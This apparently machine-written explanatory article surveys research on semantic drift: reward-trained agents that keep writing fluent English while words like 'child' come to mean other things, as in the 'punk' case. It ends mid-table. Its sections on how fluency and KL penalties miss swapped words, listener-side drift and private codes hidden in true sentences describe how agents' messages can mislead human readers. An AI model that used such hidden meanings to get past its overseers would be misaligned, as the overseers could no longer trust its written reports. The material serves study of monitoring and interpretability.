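# Semantic drift: fluent messages whose words change meaning

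## Agents that talk for reward, and what it is for a word to change meaning

Semantic drift is a shift in what artificial agents use a word or phrase to mean, away from its meaning for human speakers. It can arise when researchers train agents first on human-written text and then on success at a task. The agents may keep writing grammatical English while some of their words come to stand for other objects, attributes or actions. A person reading the messages may then assume the words have their usual meanings when the agents no longer act on those meanings.

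The agents are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the early studies, from 2019 to 2021, paired a small speaker network, which produces a message, with a small listener network, which acts on it. Some papers call them sender and receiver, or instructor and executor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were asking a similar question about large language models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

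### A round of a reference game

In a reference game, a speaker describes a target and a listener must pick it out from other items. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) builds one from cartoon scenes of two children, Jenny and Mike. Both agents receive the same two pictures, a target and a distractor, but only the speaker knows which is which.

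Suppose the target shows Jenny and Mike by a fire with a bear standing over them, and the distractor shows the same scene without the bear. "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire" is true of both pictures, so the listener would have to guess. "A bear is scaring Mike and Jenny" is true only of the target, so any listener that understands English could tell which picture is meant. The listener converts the message and each picture into lists of numbers, computes how well the message matches each picture, and picks the better match. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong choice earns −1, and then the game continues with a new pair of pictures.

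True and fluent captions are therefore not enough to win. When Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the game with ready-made captions, the success rate on the harder pairs was 81 percent when the caption was picked at random and 97 percent when a human speaker who could see the distractor chose it. That gap is the reason for training agents on reward.

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, lists other versions of the game in which the listener must reconstruct the target, may ask the speaker for more information, or works from text while the speaker works from images. In other games, such as navigation and negotiation, messages are only a means to another goal.

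### From human text to task reward

Agents learn English in pretraining. A language model learns from human text to predict each word from the words before it, and a captioning model does the same with a picture as an additional input. A sentence's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the product of the probabilities that such a model gives to its successive words. For example, three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a log-probability of about −4.2, and a likelier sentence has one closer to zero. The log-probability from a language model without access to the picture serves as a fluency score, while the one from a captioning model is a conditional score that also reflects whether the sentence suits the picture.

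Training by task reward comes next, usually with a method called policy gradient. The speaker draws a message at random according to its current probabilities, and the listener's action earns a reward. The training program then adjusts the speaker's weights to make that message more probable in that situation after a good result and less probable after a bad one. In REINFORCE, the version that Lazaridou and colleagues used, the size of the update is the reward multiplied by the gradient of the message's log-probability. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, first subtract an estimate of the reward the speaker would have expected anyway, so that only better-than-expected results make a message more probable.

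A single reward covers the whole message. When the listener chooses correctly, every word in the message therefore becomes a little more likely to be used the same way next time, including any word the speaker used wrongly.

Nothing in the reward itself corrects this. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, write the expected reward as a sum over every observation *o*, message *m* and action *a*. With S for the speaker and L for the listener, it reads:

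Σ p(*o*) · S(*m* | *o*) · L(*a* | *m*) · R(*o*, *a*)

The first factor is how often the observation occurs, the second is how likely the speaker is to send the message given that observation, and the third is how likely the listener is to take the action given that message. The reward R depends only on the observation and the action. If we swap two messages in both the speaker's and the listener's probabilities, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so the total does not change.

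Jacob and colleagues illustrate the point with a two-button game. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the pair earns its reward if the listener pushes red for the triangle and blue for the square. The ordinary English code earns full reward, but so does the reversed code, in which the speaker sends "push blue" for the triangle and the listener responds by pushing red. Joint training reaches one of these two codes from almost every starting point, and the starting point determines which.

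English has an advantage at first, because a listener fresh from pretraining responds best to it. But that advantage depends on how the listener currently responds, which training also changes. Lee and colleagues therefore expect drift whenever the reward is non-linguistic.

The same structure recurs in training large language models on problems with checkable answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning the model wrote to reach it. They measure drift by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it from P to Q, one draws texts from P and averages how much more log-probability P gives them than Q does. The result is zero only if P and Q agree everywhere, and swapping them generally changes it. Sullivan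 and Koller take P to be human language and Q to be the model's output, and average the divergence over prompts. They prove that this kind of reward sets no upper limit on the divergence, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of examples does. The proof establishes only what the reward permits, so experiments are needed to find how far a particular model drifts.

Lazaridou and colleagues also used KL divergence to limit how far the speaker drifts during training. They penalized divergence from the pretrained speaker, so the speaker loses some of its reward if its word probabilities move far from the original ones.

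### Meaning as convention

David Lewis's philosophical account of meaning in *Convention* (1969) also starts from the fact that two codes can serve equally well. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to make them fit. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* explains how this applies to language through the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea and hangs lanterns in the belfry. Revere sees the lanterns and prepares a defence. The payoffs to the two men are as follows.

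| | Revere takes one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere takes one lantern as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either matching pair of strategies works perfectly, and neither man gains by changing his strategy alone. A lantern is no better suited to signalling land than sea. The code they use depends on what each man expects of the other, and those expectations come from an agreement or from precedent.

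In Lewis's first definition, a regularity in a recurrent situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Past conformity leads people to expect more of it, and so they conform again, which Lewis puts as "we're here because we're here". For example, people in parts of Wales use Welsh because their neighbours use it. Lewis later described the use of a language as a convention of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to utter only sentences that are true in the language and hearers believe them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007).

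A convention does not need a large population. Lewis's smallest example is two people in a rowing boat who fall into a common rhythm for a few minutes. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that even a single person can hold conventions with past and future selves. This idea may also apply to a language model that writes down its reasoning and then continues from what it wrote.

Small neural networks may not have conventions in Lewis's full sense, which requires expectations, preferences and knowledge of one another's knowledge. Weaker accounts fit them better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Ruth Millikan treats a convention as a pattern that persists largely by weight of precedent, with no essential role for reason. Lepore and Stone note that biologists can explain stable signalling codes by inherited behaviour and selection alone. Semantic drift requires only what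 these accounts share with Lewis's, which is that several pairings of words and things would work and history determines which one is used. Pretraining gives two agents the history of English speakers, and joint training adds a history of their own in which no English speaker takes part.

### A table of words and things

A word-to-referent table can show a change of meaning because it records how often each word is used for each object, attribute or action. The invented example below gives the percentages for a speaker that describes tableware, before and after training on task reward.

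| Word sent | Before: cup | Before: bowl | Before: plate | After: cup | After: bowl | After: plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" | 96 | 3 | 1 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| "bowl" | 4 | 92 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 96 |
| "plate" | 1 | 5 | 94 | 1 | 95 | 4 |

"Bowl" and "plate" have swapped meanings. Suppose each word occurs equally often and the listener has learned to pick, for each word, the object the speaker most often uses it for. The speaker and listener then succeed in 94 percent of rounds before training and 96 percent after. A person who took the words in their ordinary sense would succeed in 94 percent of rounds before training and 35 percent after. "There is a plate on the table" is equally good English before and after training.

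Both halves of such a table must come from the same mix of objects. Otherwise, a speaker that occasionally calls a plate a "bowl" will seem to do so more often just because plates have become more common. The standard of comparison is also human usage, and people disagree about whether some objects are bowls or plates.

The invented table describes the speaker. A listener has its own table of what it does on receiving each word, and the two tables can change separately. In speaker-side drift, the speaker starts sending a word for new things, so a human reader forms a false belief about what the speaker observed. In listener-side drift, the listener starts acting on the word in a new way. If only the listener has drifted, the reader is right about what the speaker observed but wrong about what will happen next.

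*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) plots a speaker's words against the properties of the objects it described. A speaker with a perfect command of the original language would fill only the diagonal. Jacob and colleagues tabulated the unit that an order named against the unit that the listener built. By their exact criterion for the two-button game, a listener has drifted if training lowers its probability of pushing red on "push red" from above one half to below one half. This criterion suits a game with two actions, but it is coarse even there, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would not count.

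If only one agent drifts, reward tends to fall because its partner still follows the old code. The stable outcome is co-adaptation, in which speaker and listener adjust to each other and succeed together but not with others. For this reason, Lazaridou and colleagues expected less drift from speakers that trained with a fixed listener. One test for co-adaptation is to give the speaker's messages to a held-out listener, one that did not train with the speaker, and see whether they still work.

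### Lies, mistakes, metaphors and new terms

The definition has to separate changed meanings from other cases in which a word doesn't match the thing it is used for. Lying is the hardest of these to identify from a table. A speaker that sends "bowl" for a plate in order to mislead produces the same entry as a speaker for which "bowl" has come to mean plates. The listener's choice distinguishes the two, since the victim of a lie picks the bowl, and the lie succeeds only because the word has kept its meaning. Lewis remarked that a man who lies in Welsh is still using Welsh, although he violates its convention.

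Agents in a reference game share one reward, so neither can profit from a lie, but agents in a negotiation can. Lu and colleagues mention agents that agree on a deal and then carry out a different trade, which they call "functional drift" and list separately from semantic drift. Such an agent may have changed what "deal" stands for, or it may simply break deals, and we could not tell which from its messages alone.

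Mistakes also put entries off the diagonal. A speaker that learned English imperfectly will call some plates bowls before any task training begins, but this is not drift, because nothing has changed. A slip also lowers reward as long as the listener holds to ordinary English. In drift, the misuse recurs and the partner has adjusted to it. People often understand one another despite malapropisms, and the philosopher Donald Davidson used this fact to argue that shared conventions help communication but are not necessary for it. A listener can work out what a slip was meant to convey without the word's meaning changing, but once it responds to the same slip in the same way every time, the slip is starting to become established usage.

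A hearer understands a fresh metaphor by working out the new meaning from the old one. Lepore and Stone argue against Lewis that speakers constantly coin words and stretch established ones on the spot, perhaps without expecting to use them that way again. Speakers and hearers coordinate on these meanings even though no convention fixes them. Such figurative use is not drift, because an English speaker with enough context can follow it. It can become drift through repetition, if the agents come to respond to the new meaning directly and the old one no longer helps an outsider work it out.

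A newly coined word has no human meaning to drift from. It may baffle readers, but they can at least see that it is new. A familiar word used to mean the same thing is more misleading.

Terms that narrow to a technical sense are a borderline case. Jacob and colleagues point out that, in the study of human languages, "semantic drift" covers general terms that become specific, specific terms that become general, and names of parts that come to refer to wholes. Suppose two agents come to use "dish" only for plates. The word's meaning has narrowed, so this is semantic drift, but every sentence in which the speaker uses it for a plate is still true in English. The human reader learns less than the listener does but forms no false belief. Widening is worse in this respect, because if "plate" comes to cover bowls as well, some messages are false in English.

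### Structural and pragmatic drift

Structural drift is the loss of grammar or fluency in agents' messages. Lu and colleagues give the example of "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?", where "cat" still refers to cats. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of drift in terms of syntax. Structural drift can accompany a change of meaning, but readers can see it in the text, and it lowers the message's fluency score. The score doesn't measure what the message is about, so it can miss a change in a word's meaning when the sentence is still fluent.

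In pragmatic drift, a sentence stays fluent and true, but the agents read more into it than a human would, or read it differently. Lazaridou and colleagues report one round in which the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair may have taken the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or even a difference in the brightness of the pictures.

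One could also describe that case as a narrowing of "hat" to "yellow hat", which would make it semantic drift. If the word has narrowed, the new sense should also appear in "Jenny has a hat", whereas a private understanding of the one sentence should not carry over. A single round is not enough to tell which has happened. Lepore and Stone find the same difficulty in Lewis's signalling games, where "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" go with the same situation and the same response, so the game gives no way to separate what a signal means from what a hearer infers from it.

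Authors also differ in how broadly they use the term "semantic drift." Lu and colleagues use it for changes in word meaning. Jacob and colleagues apply it to any use of messages that is inconsistent with their natural-language meaning. In Lazaridou and colleagues' taxonomy, it concerns whether a message adequately conveys the literal content of the target. They measure it by the conditional score, which falls when a word changes meaning but also when a message contains an ordinary error about the picture. Sullivan and Koller's "language drift" is broader still, because the divergence they measure can grow when a model's style or answers change, even if every word keeps its meaning. A lower figure for drift in one of these studies is therefore not always evidence that fewer words have changed meaning.

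## Why a fluency score does not register a changed meaning

To keep agents writing ordinary English, researchers can add a fluency score to the task reward. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the speaker's reward for a message *m* is

task reward + β · log *p*(*m*)

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that a language model gives to the message and β is a weight that the researchers choose. The added term discourages broken English, but it has little effect on what the words stand for.

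### Two agents swap "child" and "dog"

In an invented reference game, every picture shows either a child or a dog sitting on grass. After pretraining, the speaker sends "a child is sitting on the grass" for a child and "a dog is sitting on the grass" for a dog. The pair earns 1 if the listener picks the right picture and −1 otherwise. If joint training swaps the meanings of "child" and "dog" for both agents, the speaker sends the "dog" sentence for a child, the listener picks the child, and the pair succeeds as often as before.

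The argument that a fluency score will miss this swap rests on four premises:

1. A fluency score depends only on the string of words.
2. The meaning of a message relates that string to a situation, which here is the picture.
3. If two words fit the same sentences, swapping them leaves the overall mix of strings almost unchanged.
4. The task reward is the same under both codes.

If all four conditions hold, the average fluency score barely changes, and the total reward is hardly higher for English than for the swapped code.

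In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) studied agents that invent a code from scratch. They described a penalty based on a text-only language model as a weak form of grounding, because the agents might still use "red" to refer to blue. They raised this as a possibility and did not measure what individual words referred to.

### What the swap costs

Suppose the language model gives the "child" sentence a probability of 0.010 and the "dog" sentence a probability of 0.008. Real sentences usually have far lower probabilities, but only the ratio matters here. The two log-probabilities are −4.61 and −4.83, which differ by ln 1.25, or about 0.22 nats (units of natural log-probability). The average score then depends on how common each kind of picture is.

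| Share of pictures that show a child | Average score, English code | Average score, swapped code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.72 | −4.72 | 0 |
| 70% | −4.67 | −4.76 | −0.09 |
| 30% | −4.76 | −4.67 | +0.09 |

When the two scenes are equally common, the speaker sends each sentence half the time under either code, so the average score is the same. When 70 percent of the pictures show children, the swapped code uses the less likely sentence 70 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. This lowers the average score by 0.4 × ln 1.25, or about 0.09 nats per message. When only 30 percent show children, the swap raises the score by the same amount. The fluency score is therefore higher for whichever code uses the likelier sentence for the more common scene, whether or not that code keeps the English meanings.

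A larger β does not solve the problem. Suppose both agents already use the swapped code and the speaker goes back to "child" for a child. The speaker gains 0.22β in fluency but loses 2 in task reward, because the listener now picks the dog. Going back increases its total reward only if β is above about 9. At that weight, though, the speaker also does better by sending the "child" sentence for dogs, whichever code the listener uses, because the fluency gain still outweighs the task loss. A fluency reward strong enough to undo the swap would make the speaker send the same sentence for every picture.

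A small push could still matter early in training, before the agents have settled on a code. Jacob and colleagues worked out which starting points lead to drift in their two-button game. They described each agent by the probability that it sends or follows the English message, and proved that joint training ends in the reversed code if the two probabilities add up to less than 1. For example, a listener that follows English 60 percent of the time will still drift if its speaker starts at 30 percent. When the two observations are equally common, the speaker's probability doesn't affect the average fluency score, so adding the score to the reward doesn't move this boundary. Agents with good pretraining start well away from the boundary, which suggests that words one of the agents learned badly are most at risk.

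### How a fluency reward can itself displace words

A fluency reward can also cause a change of meaning, because it favours common words whatever the scene. Suppose the game adds pictures of lambs, and "a lamb is sitting on the grass" has a probability of 0.0005. Replacing "lamb" with "dog" makes the sentence 16 times likelier, a gain of ln 16, or about 2.8 nats. With β at 1, this gain exceeds the speaker's loss of 2 in task reward when the listener chooses wrongly. The speaker therefore does better by calling lambs dogs, even if the listener gets every one of them wrong. A listener that is still training will then learn that "dog" sometimes refers to lambs, so the word's meaning will widen. Lee and colleagues found a similar skew in speakers trained with a fluency reward, which overused the most frequent words.

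Havrylov and Titov instead used a KL penalty towards the text-only language model. This penalty equals the speaker's average fluency score with its sign reversed, minus the entropy of its messages, which measures how varied they are for a given picture. The entropy term discourages the speaker from sending the same likely sentence every time. But the penalty is lowest when the speaker ignores the picture and draws sentences at random from the language model. If the speaker always sends one fixed sentence for each kind of picture, the entropy is zero and the child–dog swap raises the penalty by the same 0.09 nats as before.

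In their experiment, the speaker saw a photograph and the listener had to find it among 127 others. The agents succeeded in 96 percent of rounds without the penalty, using a code of their own, and in 53 percent with it, the same rate as a listener trained on human captions. The penalty also made the code more like English in how much a message depended on its most important word. But neither measure shows what any word referred to, since a code with "red" and "blue" swapped throughout could produce the same figures.

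### Words differ in frequency and in the company they keep

The premise that a swap leaves the mix of strings almost unchanged is the easiest to challenge, because few pairs of words fit the same sentences. Suppose one picture in ten shows a barking dog, and "a child is barking" is 1,000 times less likely than "a dog is barking". Swapping "dog" and "child" throughout would lower the log-likelihood by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on each of those pictures. The average drop over all pictures would be 0.69 nats, far more than the 0.09 nats from the difference in frequency.

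Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to compare two sentences in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. The model scored a sentence about a calf nursing "from its mother" as over 1,000 times more likely than one about a calf nursing "from its father". Both sentences are grammatical, so the score reflects more than grammar.

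A word's relations to other words can even be enough to work out what it refers to. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match words to kinds of image without using any labelled pictures. A vision model turned the images of each class into an average list of numbers, and a language model did the same for descriptions of the class. The researchers then compared distances only within each set. For example, "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane", and the same is true of pictures of them. They searched for the pairing of words and images that made the two sets of distances agree best. With ten classes, the best combinations of models got 80 percent of the pairs right on one dataset and 100 percent on another, against 10 percent by chance.

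This result is evidence that text contains some information about reference. If two agents swapped "child" and "dog" everywhere, a researcher with enough of their messages might discover the swap from the surrounding words. But the method of Schnaus and colleagues needs a whole set of words and a whole set of images, while a fluency reward scores one message at a time. The method's accuracy also fell as the number of classes grew. Schnaus and colleagues note that symmetry can make more than one pairing equally good, which is probably nearly true of "left" and "right" in many games.

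A trained speaker can also easily avoid the fluency penalty by swapping words only where either one fits. It can keep writing "a dog is barking" for a barking dog and swap the words in sentences about sitting on grass. It can also leave out the barking and mention only the grass. Because dissimilar words appear in different contexts, swapping them consistently lowers the fluency score a lot, while swapping similar words, or swapping only in neutral sentences, lowers it little.

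### Long messages have to fit together

A fluency score depends on the whole string, so in a long message each sentence affects how plausible the others are. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with two openings that GPT-3 gave about the same probability, one mentioning a reef and the other an ocean basin. When they added the same sentence about sea turtles "at the reef" to both, the first text came out about 10,000 times more probable than the second. If a speaker used a word in its English sense in one sentence and in a new sense in the next, the probability of its message could fall by a similar factor.

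Their theory shows how far this kind of evidence can go. A reader collects messages in an unknown language and considers every possible dictionary. The reader then chooses the one whose translations are most plausible in total. In one of their models, every message states that one animal eats another. If *n* is the number of animals in the target language, *d* the average number of such facts per animal, α the agreement between the two languages' facts, *r* the number of animals in the unknown language and *m* the number of messages, then with at least 99 percent probability the translation error is at most a constant times

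log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) · √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

The second term shrinks as the reader collects more messages, but the first does not, so some errors can remain even with unlimited data. For instance, two groups of three animals with the same pattern of who eats whom may be impossible to tell apart. The first term becomes small when the language expresses many facts about each animal.

Suppose 70 percent of the pictures in the child–dog game show children. Exchanging the two words back in 100 messages from the swapped code raises their total log-probability by about 8.9 nats, which makes the corrected set roughly 7,500 times likelier. This comparison of the two dictionaries would be strong evidence of a swap only if the pictures in the game followed the same frequencies as the language model's text. With 30 percent children, the same comparison would favour the wrong dictionary, and with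 equal numbers it would favour neither.

Coherence is thus most useful against patchy drift. If the agents swap two words consistently and the surrounding sentences suit both, the message remains as coherent as before. For example, swapping the names and pronouns throughout a story about Jenny and Mike leaves the story equally coherent, but the wrong child holds the ball. Many messages in reference games are also a single short sentence, which leaves little text to check for coherence.

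### A large language model's scores reflect facts about the world

A score based on text may also capture some meaning. Text describes the world, so a model that learns to predict it picks up a good deal about which events happen. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Event knowledge in large language models*, using pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. The five models gave possible sentences, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", a higher probability than impossible reversals, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", in 93 to 98 percent of pairs. When the choice was between a likely and an unlikely event, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, the models preferred the likely one in 74 to 84 percent of pairs, while people's plausibility ratings favored it in 95 percent.

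A third set of pairs is closest to the child–dog swap. When both versions were plausible, as with a cheerleader kissing a quarterback or the reverse, the models gave them similar scores. That is appropriate for a model of plausibility, but it means the score can't be used to tell who kissed whom on a given occasion. Kauf and colleagues also found that the scores depended on surface features of the sentences as well as plausibility.

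Even impossible statements do not always get a low score. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested separately the effects of whether an event is possible and whether its words are related to the context. Under some conditions, every model tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance at giving the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer", because brakes are more closely related to cars, even though only the explorer could conceivably write a ticket.

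World knowledge therefore helps when drift leads agents to write absurd things, and better models may catch more of these cases. But when the drifted message is false but ordinary, world knowledge doesn't help. Children and dogs both sit on grass, so general knowledge can't determine which one is in the picture. A language model could do better if it also received a written description of the scene, but its score would then be conditional on that description.

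### Scores and penalties that take the picture into account

A conditional score does register the swap. Suppose a pretrained captioning model, shown a child on the grass, writes the "child" sentence 98 percent of the time and the "dog" sentence 2 percent of the time. The conditional score of the "dog" sentence is lower by ln 49, or about 3.9 nats. The mix of pictures no longer matters, because the model scores each sentence given the picture it is paired with.

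A KL penalty towards the pretrained speaker works in a similar way if that speaker receives the same input. Lazaridou and colleagues used such a penalty. In the example, a speaker that always says "dog" for a child receives a penalty of ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, which is more than 40 times the average penalty for the swap under the fluency score. A speaker that says "dog" half the time receives a penalty of 1.3 nats, so the KL penalty starts to act well before the swap is complete.

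The penalty also needs a much lower weight. If the listener has adopted the swapped code, a speaker that goes back to "child" loses 2 in task reward and lowers its penalty by about 3.9 nats, so going back raises its total reward once the weight on the penalty is above about 0.51. The same penalty favours "dog" for a picture of a dog, so unlike a very strong fluency reward, it does not push the speaker towards using one sentence for everything.

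The two constraints differ when several captions are correct. A reward for the conditional score favours the most likely caption for each picture. The KL penalty is zero only when the speaker produces the same captions as the pretrained speaker in the same proportions, so it preserves variety. Both discourage captions that are true but rare, and in a reference game a rare detail often distinguishes the target.

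Both also depend on the quality of the pretrained model. If it already called 30 percent of children dogs, the penalty for always doing so would be only 1.2 nats. A change can also be easy to overlook if a researcher watches only the average penalty during training, because a complete swap that affects one picture in a hundred adds just 0.04 nats to that average.

In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, the penalty clearly helped, mostly in ways visible in the text. Without it, reward training produced messages that kept repeating "camping", and people who received the speaker's messages picked the right picture 62 percent of the time. With the penalty, the average fluency score rose from −442 to about −12, and people succeeded 69 percent of the time. People did better, at 78 percent, with the captioning model that had never trained on the task reward. The penalized speaker's own listener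 reached 79 percent. Private word meanings probably do not explain all of the gap between that listener and the human players, because a held-out listener reached 77 percent with the same messages. Some of the messages were wrong about the picture, such as one that put Mike "on the tent".

Havrylov and Titov trained their speaker on human captions for a quarter of the images while it played the game with the rest. Its captions resembled human ones about as closely as those of a speaker trained on captions alone. This suggests the game did not change the meanings of its words much, although overlap with human captions measures only indirectly what words refer to.

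### Why the penalty misses a change in the listener

The KL penalty depends only on the speaker, so if the speaker has not changed since pretraining, the penalty is zero whatever the listener does.

In the child–dog game, if only the listener drifted, the task reward would correct it, but other tasks may reward such drift. In the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues studied, the speaker could only choose from stock instructions written by people, but the listener still began to build spearmen in response to some orders for swordmen.

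The agents can also build a private code from true sentences while incurring only a small penalty. Suppose both pictures show a child, one in a red shirt and one in a blue shirt, and the pretrained speaker uses "a child is sitting on the grass" and "a child is on the lawn" equally often for each. An English-speaking listener can only guess which picture is meant. If the speaker starts to send the first sentence for red shirts and the second for blue ones, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, before weighting. Once the listener has learned the pattern, the average task reward rises from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0.52, which was enough to undo the child–dog swap, the penalty is only 0.36, well below the gain in reward. A person who reads the messages will find nothing false in them, but will not learn the colour of the shirt.

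A penalty could cover the listener if it applied to messages and responses together. Sullivan and Koller define drift in this way for a reasoning model, whose written reasoning plays the part of the message and whose answer plays the part of the response. By the rules of probability, their divergence splits into two parts:

divergence in the reasoning + average divergence in the answer, given the reasoning

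A penalty on the text alone limits only the first part. Sullivan and Koller illustrate the second with a task that people usually get wrong. They argue that if a model wrote the same faulty reasoning as people but followed it with correct answers, its interpretation of that reasoning must have changed. The model might instead have reached the answers without using the reasoning, and the mismatch between reasoning and answers is not enough to show which happened.

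Limiting the joint divergence also restricts the expected reward. Sullivan and Koller prove that, for any fixed limit, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward, because the highest-scoring model would put all its probability on the most likely correct answer, while people spread theirs over several answers. They did not test this result in experiments, and for many practical tasks loosening the limit may raise the reward only slightly. A joint penalty would also penalize a model that became better at the task while every word kept its meaning.

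## Translating through English: "punk" for "child"

Lee and colleagues were the first to measure a word changing its meaning under task reward. Their speaker translates French into English, and their listener translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the English can change as long as the listener adapts to it. The test sentences also have human English versions, so the researchers could check the speaker's English against them.

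### The translation game

Both agents first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks. They then trained together on Multi30k, a collection of about 30,000 photographs, each with a caption in English, French and German. The speaker receives the French caption and writes an English message, and the listener receives only that message. The listener learns by supervised training to make the correct German caption more probable. The speaker learns by REINFORCE, with this reward:

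log *p*(German caption | message)

The probability is the one the listener assigns to the correct German caption. Neither agent receives the human English caption at this stage. The speaker tended to repeat words until its messages became very long, so Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French caption.

They then tested two additions to the reward. The first is the fluency score, with weight β₁:

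log *p*(German caption | message) + β₁ · log *p*(message)

The second comes from an image-matching model, which estimates how probable the photograph is given the message:

log *p*(German caption | message) + β₂ · log *p*(photograph | message)

The speaker itself never receives the photograph. The image affects only its reward.

### What happened to the English

Lee and colleagues measured both translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a human reference. The figures for joint training are averages over three runs. In the table, "Wikipedia" and "captions" refer to the language model's training data, WikiText103 and MS COCO respectively.

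| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener trains, speaker stays fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and fluency (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, fluency (Wikipedia) and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task reward and fluency (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
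| Task reward, fluency (captions) and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Task reward alone raised the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by about 15. The listener reached a German score of 22.37 when it trained with a fixed speaker, so about three quarters of the German gain required no change in the English. Every speaker with an added constraint produced better German than the speakers whose English drifted most, so the agents did not need a private code to succeed at this task.

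The Wikipedia fluency reward restored about 9 points of the English score, and images added another 2. The gain from images is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.25 without images and 1.91 with them. A significance test found a difference at p < 0.02, but it compared sentences from only one run of each kind, so the difference could still come from chance variation between runs. Images also raised the English score by 1.1 to 1.2 points with each of the three other language models tested, which is better evidence that they help.

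The language model's training text mattered more than the images did. A fluency reward based on captions gave a higher English score without images (25.05) than one based on Wikipedia gave with images (23.65). The reference sentences are also captions, so some of this advantage probably comes from matching their style.

The speaker with the fluency reward alone also scored slightly better on fluency than the speaker with both additions, yet its English was further from the reference. This fits the argument that a fluency score does not measure what words stand for. But BLEU depends on wording as well as meaning, and the printed examples show other reasons for the gap. For an old man in a black jacket, the speaker without images wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table" and added stray quotation marks, while the speaker with images kept the word "black". Leaving out a colour and adding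 punctuation both lower BLEU without changing any word's meaning, as does writing "kid" instead of "child". The 15-point drop therefore combines every kind of drift, and the share due to changed word meanings could be small.

### Fifteen of thirty-five

One model trained on task reward alone often wrote "punk" for "child" in its English messages. In the Multi30k development set, 35 examples had "child" in the English reference, and the model used "punk" in 15 of them. No training text associated "punk" with children, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the agents acquired this use during joint training. They found fewer such substitutions with the fluency reward and none in the model with both fluency and image rewards.

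They print two of the messages. For a child on a rock, the speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen" ("a child sits on a rock"), which matches the reference translation exactly. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, the speaker wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The listener again translated "punk" as "kind", but wrote that the child was reading a book.

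Both messages are ungrammatical, so they show a word with a changed meaning but not a fluent sentence that would mislead its reader. The substitutions under the fluency reward would be closer to such a sentence, but Lee and colleagues do not give an example or say how many there were.

The figure of 15 in 35 also gives only the share of children for whom the speaker used "punk", about 43 percent. Lee and colleagues do not report what the speaker wrote in the other 20 examples, or whether it used "punk" for adults too. If it did, the word's meaning may have widened to something like "person", and the listener may have inferred from the rest of the message that the person was a child.

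Still, 15 repetitions are much better evidence than a single odd sentence. As an example of semantic drift, Lu and colleagues cite another message from the same experiment in which "old teaching" stands for an old man. The listener did output "mann", but it could have done so from "old" alone, since many captions describe men. In the "punk" messages, "broken" appears in place of "rock" and "airline" in place of "table", and the listener translated both correctly. These may also be changes of meaning, but with one example of each, we cannot tell them from errors that the listener corrected.

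The absence of such cases in the model with image rewards is weaker evidence than the 15 examples. Which word comes to stand for "child" depends largely on chance, so in another run the model might use a different word for it, or use the wrong word for something else. To rule out drift, a researcher would have to check every common word in several runs.

### How image matching anchors content words

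The image-matching model learned from human captions to match each caption more closely to its own photograph than to others. A message with "child" should therefore match a photograph of a child better than the same message with "punk" instead.

Suppose the matching model gives the right photograph a probability of 0.6 when the message contains "child" and 0.2 when it contains "punk". Writing "punk" then lowers the speaker's reward by β₂ · ln 3, or about 1.1β₂. The listener can learn to translate "punk" as "kind", so that the change no longer lowers the task reward. But the matching model's penalty remains, because its weights are fixed and still reflect human usage. If it trained along with the agents, it could also learn to associate "punk" with children, and the penalty would disappear.

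To see which words each reward preserved, Lee and colleagues counted how often the speaker produced a word when the human reference contained it. The percentages by part of speech are as follows.

| Training | "to" | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
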